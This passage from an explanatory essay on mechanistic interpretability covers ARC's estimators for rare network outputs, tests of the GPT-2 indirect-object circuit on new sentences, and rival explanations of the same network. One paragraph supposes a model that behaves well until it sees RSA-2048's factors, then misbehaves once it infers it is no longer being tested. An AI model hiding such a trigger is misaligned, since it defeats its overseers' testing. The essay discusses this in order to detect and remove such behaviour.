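The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, because its approximations build up from layer to layer, like those in the compact proofs. Sampling avoids this problem because it runs the whole network exactly each time. With two hidden layers, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000, but with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to the depth raised to the power K. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight.

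The method is most impressive on rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. They compared their method with running the network on 5,695 samples, which takes about as much arithmetic. Once an event is rarer than about 1 in 5,695, sampling usually misses it entirely and is less accurate on average than always guessing zero. The mechanistic estimates were typically within 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. They remained more accurate than every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

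The method can estimate the probability of a rare event because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution, including the part that samples rarely reach. The result is only as accurate as the estimated shape, and random weights make that shape easier to estimate. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so the distribution of its input stays close to a bell curve, and the first few cumulants describe most of the difference. Training adjusts the weights together, so it can make particular higher-order relations important.

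For example, three values could each be equally likely to be +1 or −1, with the first two independent and the third equal to their product. Any two of them look unrelated. A method that keeps only averages and pairs would give all three a 1/8 chance of being +1 together, but the true chance is 1/4, because the third is always +1 when the other two are. A third-order cumulant would show this, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has more than 160 billion sets of three, and training could equally create a relation among ten neurons. If a catastrophic output depended on such a relation, the usual summary might barely reflect it, and the estimated probability of that output could be badly wrong.

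ARC plans to use the explanation to specify which higher-order relations the estimator should track, and to update the explanation after every step of training. Its researchers compare this with a mathematical proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts as one, and the update is the inductive step, which they expect to be much harder. One experiment suggests why the update is needed. The researchers trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is assured only for random networks, and the small one stopped being random as it learned. Similar methods now work for several other problems, including estimating the fraction of possible solutions that satisfy a random logic puzzle,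 but none of these problems has learned parameters (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*).

### A contest and a refuted conjecture

In June 2026 ARC opened a contest to find better estimators for random networks. Contestants could use any method, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. The first round with prizes used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. For the next round, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

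A contestant writing as jamesrahenry describes how far such methods fell short in the first round. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with its true value and found that even then the formulas would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own measurements, formulas and sampling perform equally well at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, and at more than 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide. The second round's networks are well within the range where formulas do better, so a win for formulas there wouldn't show that they are better in general. Two teams also found that multiplying the formulas' answer by about 0.992 made it roughly three times as accurate, and nobody can explain why. Vincenti would have recognised this as an engineer's correction factor, and there is no particular reason to expect the same number to work for networks of another shape.

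ARC's researchers had also hoped to prove something stronger than the matching sampling principle. With N runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, and the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. This would have helped with the missing definition. Instead of asking whether an estimator was "mechanistic", researchers could have searched for any estimator with a finite total, which is a purely mathematical property and therefore much easier for AI systems to work with.

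An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and announced it on 4 December 2026 in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. It refutes only the version of the conjecture that counts how many parts of the input an estimator looks at. The version about computing time is very likely false too, but disproving it may require a further assumption about which problems are hard for computers. Estimators with a finite total exist for some problems, such as the random logic puzzles.

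The counterexample shows that an estimator can't always beat sampling. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires the estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as a small setback for their programme as a whole, but it is a bigger setback for the hope of a simple formal definition. They note that some refined kinds of sampling have a finite total without being mechanistic, so the property would have been an imperfect substitute even if the conjecture had been true.

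### Estimates for new kinds of input

A mechanistic estimator can handle a change in the inputs without any new runs. Suppose the two inputs to the neuron with weights 3 and 4 stop being independent and now have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of their weighted sum becomes

√(3² + 4² + 2 × 3 × 4 × 0.5) = √37 ≈ 6.08

and the average output rises from 1.99 to 2.43. A sampler would have to collect new data, or at least reweight the old. In a whole network, someone would change the cumulants at the first layer and repeat the calculation. The answer would still be accurate only if the method's approximations suited the new inputs, which the theorem doesn't promise.

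This also requires a mathematical description of the new inputs. Such a description is easy to give for bell curves and possible for board games, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Researchers have only a very large number of examples, and a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that other messages will resemble them. Winer lists a way to handle such real-world inputs among the things ARC's programme still needs.

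One way around this is to use a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs, and to treat the two networks as one. ARC gives the example of a program that generates animal pictures for a classifier. The combined network has simple random inputs, so the estimator can in principle work on it. But the result describes how the classifier behaves on the generator's pictures, and someone has to show separately that these resemble the pictures it will be given in use. Thomas Bouch's calculations for the Tay Bridge similarly depended on his figure for the wind.

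A description can sometimes cover inputs that no tester could produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors, from which it infers that it is no longer in a test built by people who couldn't find them. Testers can still describe that input exactly, as two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. ARC's researchers want their estimators to work with such descriptions, so that they could train the bad behaviour out of the model without ever finding the factors.

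## Indirect objects in GPT-2: a circuit tested on new sentences

Researchers often study a language model on a narrow family of sentences that they write themselves. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used 15 templates for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", filled with random names, places and objects. The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because she receives the drink. John is the subject.

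The team wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name. The model gives each possible next word a score, and on 100,000 of these sentences it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The scores are logarithmic, and the right name led by 3.56 on average. A lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John".

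### Detect, suppress, copy

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a simple procedure:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the proposed circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. Each head computes a query at the current word and a key at that word and every earlier one, and attends most to the words whose keys best match the query.

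| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
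| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight others | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to chosen later parts of the model and leaves its other effects alone. They first identified the heads that most affect the final scores, then the earlier heads that most affect those heads, and so on.

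Some of their tests did not depend on the templates. They calculated from the weights what a name mover would output if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also ran the model on random sequences of tokens, and found that two of the duplicate-token heads still attended strongly to earlier copies of the current token. These tests come closest to testing a steel bar's strength in a laboratory. The team understood the S-inhibition heads less well, and did not know what determines where they attend.

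To test the whole circuit, the researchers ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that had three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next but loses which name occurred twice. The right name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

The researchers got the 3.10 by running what was left of the network, including all its neurons, which they had not ablated. They did not calculate it from the descriptions of the heads, as an engineer calculates the stress in a beam. With the neurons after the first layer removed, the model could not do the task at all. So the researchers had a list of the circuit's parts and a rough account of how they fit together, but no composition rule that gives numbers.

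Two other tests exposed gaps in the circuit. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of those heads to the circuit as backups. In the second test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the leads. The two agreed for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets for which the leads differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original lead.

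The explanation did yield one successful prediction outside the templates. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, it should do worse when Mary's name is also repeated. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Taken literally, the procedure would also rule out both names and leave no answer, but the model still preferred "Mary" more than three-quarters of the time.

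Later tests showed that an explanation like this can fail on new sentences in three ways. It can describe a part too narrowly, its circuit can leave out parts that matter in other sentences, or the score used to support it can be misleading.

### When both names occur twice

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked inside the model on sentences that should defeat the procedure. They added "Mary was happy" to some and a further sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", to others, and ran 200 sentences of each kind:

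| Occurrences of each name | Model's lead for "Mary" | Circuit's lead for "Mary" | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On the last kind of sentence, the model makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", while the circuit makes it about 24 times as probable. Using the circuit to predict the model would therefore give the right name but greatly overestimate the model's preference for it.

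The circuit does this well because of the way researchers test it. The circuit includes a path into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary". Researchers replace whatever arrives from other words with an average, so the test removes the effect of the repeated "Mary" and leaves John as the name to suppress. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

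Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to find new circuits for the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and 110 connections, plus ten connections from the second "Mary" and ten from the third. These circuits had a faithfulness of 77% and 78%. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of its heads. The explanation that these heads suppress the subject generalised less well, because they respond to any repeated name. When two names are repeated, the S-inhibition heads divide their attention between them.

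In the original templates, the subject is always the only repeated name, so more of those sentences could not have distinguished "suppress the subject" from "suppress whatever is repeated". This failure comes from fitting a description to data, but it was avoidable. The test on random tokens had already shown that duplicate-token heads respond to repetition even when there is no subject. A description based on that test would have suggested that a second "Mary" would trigger them too.

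It would not have given the size of the effect, which depends on how the model chooses between two repeated names. That choice depends partly on the order of the names. Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". Nainani and colleagues left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

### Objects that change the answer

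The three-step procedure involves only names, so the object John gives to Mary should not matter. To find where the circuit departs most from the model, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 ordinary sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that had three different names. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the ordinary sentence and set the rest of the model to its values from the three-name sentence. They compared the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is certain of a word and the circuit gives it a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 14.

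The average was 5.15, and the worst case, 14.64, came from "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with background values from a sentence in which Daniel gives someone a drink. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. This led the researchers to suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they had only eight objects to compare.

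This test is harsh because KL divergence covers every possible next word, whereas the circuit was meant to explain only the choice between two names. The background also came from a sentence with a different object and place. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the object and place, the average divergence fell to 0.59, though the worst case was still 8.83. In one matched pair, Jacob gives someone a necklace, and the circuit predicted "Jacob" while the model predicted "Stephen".

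Their defence of the harsher version is good. If the object and place play no part in the mechanism, swapping them should change nothing, yet it made the average divergence almost nine times as large. Good results were also possible, since a published circuit for completing a span of years ("from the year 1694 to 16") had the same top prediction as the model even in its ten worst cases.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found stronger evidence by studying the model's mistakes. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 new sentences. The original circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. This low figure barely affects the average score because mistakes make up less than 1% of the sentences. Circuits from three automatic search methods reproduced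 between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes.

To find what the circuit was missing, the team then considered 3,574 ways of restoring one head's output at one kind of position in the sentence, and selected 63. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on the other sentences fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes, and shifting the circuit's scores towards the subject reproduced 20.4%.

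Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 mistakes that the extension had reproduced. They copied each sentence with "snack" as the object, then patched only the information about the object from the copy into the circuit. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same patch, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object often acts by changing how strongly these heads suppress the subject. Separately, five heads in the first layer alter the key at the correct name, so the name movers attend to it less. This effect alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes. The researchers do not know which property of an object causes the mistakes.

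This failure closely resembles the one at Tacoma Narrows, which also involved an omitted mechanism. The heads in the circuit do roughly what the account describes, but something the account leaves out also acts on them. It rarely changes the answer in familiar sentences, but it might matter much more in others. Researchers have an advantage over bridge designers, because they can inspect all 144 heads and use a program to search through them. But this search was guided by the model's known mistakes, so nothing would have guided it to a mechanism that never changed the answer in the 15 templates.

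### Scores that depend on the ablation

All these results depend on how agreement between circuit and model is measured, which involves choices that researchers often treat as details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways. The original 87% came from ablating whole heads. When they ablated individual connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%, even though the circuit's description specifies connections. Scores fell when they took replacement values from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ignored which words each head was supposed to act on. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

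The score even depends on whether we divide before or after averaging. Suppose the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 3/2.5 = 120%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang's team divided the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gives a substantially higher figure for their circuit. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can combine sentences where the circuit's lead far exceeds the model's with others where the circuit fails.

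Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct choice, because the ablation helps to define the task. They show this with tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. One computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that information with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the calculation, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic methods recovered the circuits perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation that defined the correct circuit.

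A score can thus be informative if it comes with its conditions, like the voltage limits for a logic gate. It is more worrying if researchers use the score to choose between circuits and it favours the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by editing published circuits. They replaced some of a circuit's connections, from a single one up to 75%, with an equal number from outside it, which gave them many circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit on 100 sentences by how closely its probabilities matched the model's. On 100 other sentences, they checked how often it gave the model's answer. For pairs of edited indirect-object circuits, the results were:

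| Replacement values used for the score | Pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit | Average shortfall in agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From other sentences | 6.1% | 2.75 points |
| Averages | 24.7% | 6.27 points |
| Zeros | 19.5% | 14.99 points |

The check on the second set of sentences always used replacement values from other sentences, so the last two rows partly measure disagreement between kinds of ablation. The first row is the fairest test. The 6.1% error rate is low partly because many of these circuits differed greatly in quality, which made them easier to rank. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four automatic methods had found on four language tasks, using the same kind of replacement for the score and the check. The worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

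The researchers attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so those parts run under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences. The researchers had selected those 100 cases because the error persisted, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't show how common the problem is. Nobody has a data sheet of acceptable inputs for an attention head, and researchers can't easily tell when an ablation has pushed a head outside the conditions in which its description holds.

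Misleading scores and too-narrow descriptions both come from fitting to data. A search program keeps whatever scores well under one kind of ablation on one set of sentences, and some of what it keeps fits that test better than it fits the model.

### Circuits found from different data

If circuits are fitted to data, different data should produce different circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a simpler task than indirect objects. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the model's training text, matched word length across the bands, and added a mixed set as a control. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters),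 five word sets and three fresh samples.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger, but further tests gave no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections found only with one band's words also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections common to most bands gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Internal values from a run on one band's words also worked in runs on another's. Repeated extractions within a single band produced different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished them.

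This is almost the reverse of what happened with the repeated names. There the list of heads stayed the same while the circuit's predictions went wrong. Here the list of connections changed with the data while the computation carried over from rare words to common ones. Knowledge of the computation therefore extrapolated better than the diagram did. (Other work suggests caution about the details. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that a name mover can carry entirely different internal signals in different sentence templates while keeping the same general role.)

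The team also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates how well they perform. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the stable part of a circuit from the parts that depend on which examples were used to find it. For indirect objects, they started with 100 example sentences and an ordinary search method. In one version, they deleted each sentence with 95% probability, leaving about five, and ran the search on those. They repeated this 1,000 times and kept a connection only if they were confident that more than 90% of such runs would select it.

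The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose someone changes nine of the 100 sentences. The chance that a run includes none of those nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the change can affect at most 37% of runs. Even if all of those runs turned against a connection, more than 90% − 37% = 53% would still select it, which is a majority. With ten changes, the figure could drop just below half. In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ the required share of runs, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

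pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

On ordinary sentences, the certified circuit got every answer right with 12.9% of the model's 32,491 connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%. Anani and colleagues then tried longer sentences with distractions. In one, Jennifer talks about a snack while Nicholas looks around a school, and Nicholas later gives a snack to someone. The certified circuit again got everything right, but needed 48.7% of the connections. The researchers report each result at the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on those sentences, so a size chosen on ordinary sentences might have done worse on the new ones.

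On a harder set of altered sentences, the model was right 79% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. The higher accuracy is a defect for predicting the model, because a circuit that is right 91% of the time must disagree with a model that is right 79% of the time on at least 12% of the sentences. The researchers nevertheless count it as an advantage. The same problem is worse in their results for image classifiers, where the full network recognised 7% of the objects in one set of difficult photographs and the certified circuits recognised 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could have scored 100% by answering "crocodile" every time.

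The guarantee covers which connections the search selects when a few examples change, but not how the circuit will behave on a new kind of sentence, which amounts to changing all 100 examples. Repeated searches can also produce certified circuits that all omit the same mechanism. GPT-2 small gets fewer than one in 100 of the ordinary sentences wrong, so a run on five of them would usually include no mistakes. Connections that matter only for those mistakes would then have little chance of being selected, however many times the search is repeated.

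## When more than one explanation fits the same network

The original GPT-2 templates could not show whether the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject or any repeated name. If rival explanations like these are common, a reverse-engineered explanation may be no better a guide to new inputs than the data behind it. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers accept an explanation of a network because it matches what the network does, with and without interventions, on some set of inputs.
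2. Other explanations match equally well on those inputs.
3. These explanations disagree about other inputs.
4. So the match is no reason to trust what any one of them predicts there.

We can call this the inheritance argument because it implies that an explanation inherits the limits of the data people used to choose it.

In every science, more than one explanation fits the data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of readings from a beam, yet engineers can still predict how beams behave. An argument that rival explanations prevent people from predicting a network therefore needs evidence that those explanations are serious and that they disagree about things people want to predict.

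### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested step 2 on networks so small that a computer could list their explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers wanted to know which logic gates the network used on the way to its answer. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, including these two:

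(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four inputs, but a broken gate affects them differently. If the gate for A AND B sticks at 0, the first formula gives the wrong output when both inputs are 1. The second formula has no such gate, but if its gate for A AND NOT B sticks at 0, it gives the wrong output when A is 1 and B is 0.

The team first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then, for each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' values. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per subnetwork.

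Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's gates, meaning that patching in values from another input always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both candidates passed, with 159 different ways of matching gates to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which might be encouraging for language models, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that could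 each replace those layers.

Some differences between explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on how much detail someone chooses to include, so it can't be unique. For example, "it adds angles" and "it adds angles at five particular frequencies" are compatible descriptions of the modular addition network. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude harmless differences by fixing the level of detail and ignoring explanations that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

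The XOR tests were fairly easy to pass, however. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and a subnetwork passed if it gave the right answers. The formula for modular addition had to match the network's scores on every possible sum and predict which ablations would hurt performance, so presumably far fewer competing explanations could pass.

The XOR experiment also provides little evidence about step 3. All 85 subnetworks are right on all four possible XOR inputs, so no XOR problem is left on which they could differ. They could still make different predictions about damage, or about an input such as 0.5 that isn't part of the task. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An astronomer can use either to predict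 where a planet will be.

### Two routes to the same output

Redundancy is a common source of rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output. Preferring small circuits rules out only the circuit with both parts, which is the correct description. No other general preference is a basis for choosing between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

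A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but it would output 0 if B alone produced the output. The same test on B rules out the circuit with A alone, so only the full description remains. As long as one candidate matches every test result, further tests can only shorten the list of rivals.

In this example, we know which interventions to try. In a large network, a second route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. The backup name movers in GPT-2 went unnoticed until researchers ablated the main ones. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the network needs that component.

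### How to read any algorithm into a network

In most networks, a quantity such as "which name came first" involves many neurons at once. To test whether a network uses it, researchers need an alignment map. The map converts a layer's values into a new list of the same length, in which certain positions stand for the variables of a proposed algorithm, and it can convert the list back. The test has four steps:

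- Run the network on one input and convert the layer's values.
- Replace the numbers for one variable with those from a second input.
- Convert the list back and let the network finish.
- Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of swaps that pass is called interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which essentially rotate the list of values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is acceptable. They proved that some map then aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

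- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some set of values that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second one almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

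The theorem holds, roughly, because the map can compute the algorithm itself. Since the layer's values differ for every input, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and calculate the algorithm's variables. After the swap, it can calculate the algorithm's answer and set the layer to values that make the rest of the network give that answer. The network provides little more than a code for each input and a way to produce each output. Similarly, when a curve has as many adjustable numbers as there are data points, a perfect fit doesn't show where the next point will be.

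Sutter and colleagues then trained maps of this kind on real networks. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible maps reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't meet its last assumption. A second task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. On this task, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on a small untrained network.

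This strongly supports step 2, but the same experiments also partly answer step 3. The researchers call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names were absent from the training sentences, so the maps had apparently learned something about particular names. Changing the names was enough to show that the explanation came from the flexible maps rather than the network.

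Linear maps were also less prone to false matches. Their accuracy on indirect objects roughly followed the model's own progress in training and came close to perfect only at the end. Even so, Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify requiring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may add something that the model lacks. Requiring linearity may also make researchers miss quantities that the network stores in another way, but without that requirement they have no principled limit on how much of the computation the map may perform.

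### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

A network with random weights can serve as a control for an interpretability method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from Google, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes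 on the copies. Random weights scramble words in a consistent way, so a review that contains "awful" still produces different internal values from one that contains "wonderful".

The random copies provide a simple statistical test. If b of B copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If none of 20 random copies does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some results pass the test. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies when probes had to identify parts of speech, and so did the later layers of a small Pythia model when probes had to locate places on a map.

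Researchers have found similar problems with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model usually writes a description of each feature from examples of text that activate it, and the description scores well if it helps predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared.

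The usual score doesn't measure a difference between the features of the random and trained models. Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, however deep the layer, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Training could not change the random part in some versions and could change it only slightly in another. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of whether features can be used to edit the model's output, they scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72. The team also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some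 features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth found 43%.

This shows that the match in step 1 can be easy to achieve, but not that every explanation of a random network is false. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation by preserving the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this correctly. Comparison with random networks is easy enough to become routine, but it can't show which of two incompatible explanations of a trained network is correct, because both could do better than any explanation of a random one.

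### Any input can be run

Researchers choose the set of inputs that Step 1 refers to. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that only computing power limits what people can observe and alter in an artificial network. Neuroscientists have far less access to brains. A researcher who suspects that two explanations conflict on sentences with two repeated names can write such sentences and run the network on them, as Nainani and colleagues did with GPT-2.

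This is a good reply, but someone first has to think of the kind of input on which the explanations disagree. And if researchers run the network on every input they care about, they no longer need the explanation to predict the results, which is the extrapolator's circle again. The reply is most useful when the results on a few inputs are representative of many. If testing 200 sentences of a new kind rules out all but one explanation, that explanation may be a reasonable guide to the millions of other sentences of that kind.

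Access to the weights allows a stronger reply. Guarantees like those of Gross and colleagues for small networks hold whether or not the explanation behind them is right, so the inheritance argument doesn't apply to them.

### Representations native to the network

In reply to the theorem about alignment maps, Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. Such a map is useful for control because it specifies how to alter the network's internals to get the result the algorithm would give. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

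The main example is the task with two pairs of objects. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If she compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can distinguish up from down. But this prediction also depends on how her mind carries out the method, because the arrows have to affect the same internal state that recorded whether the faces matched.

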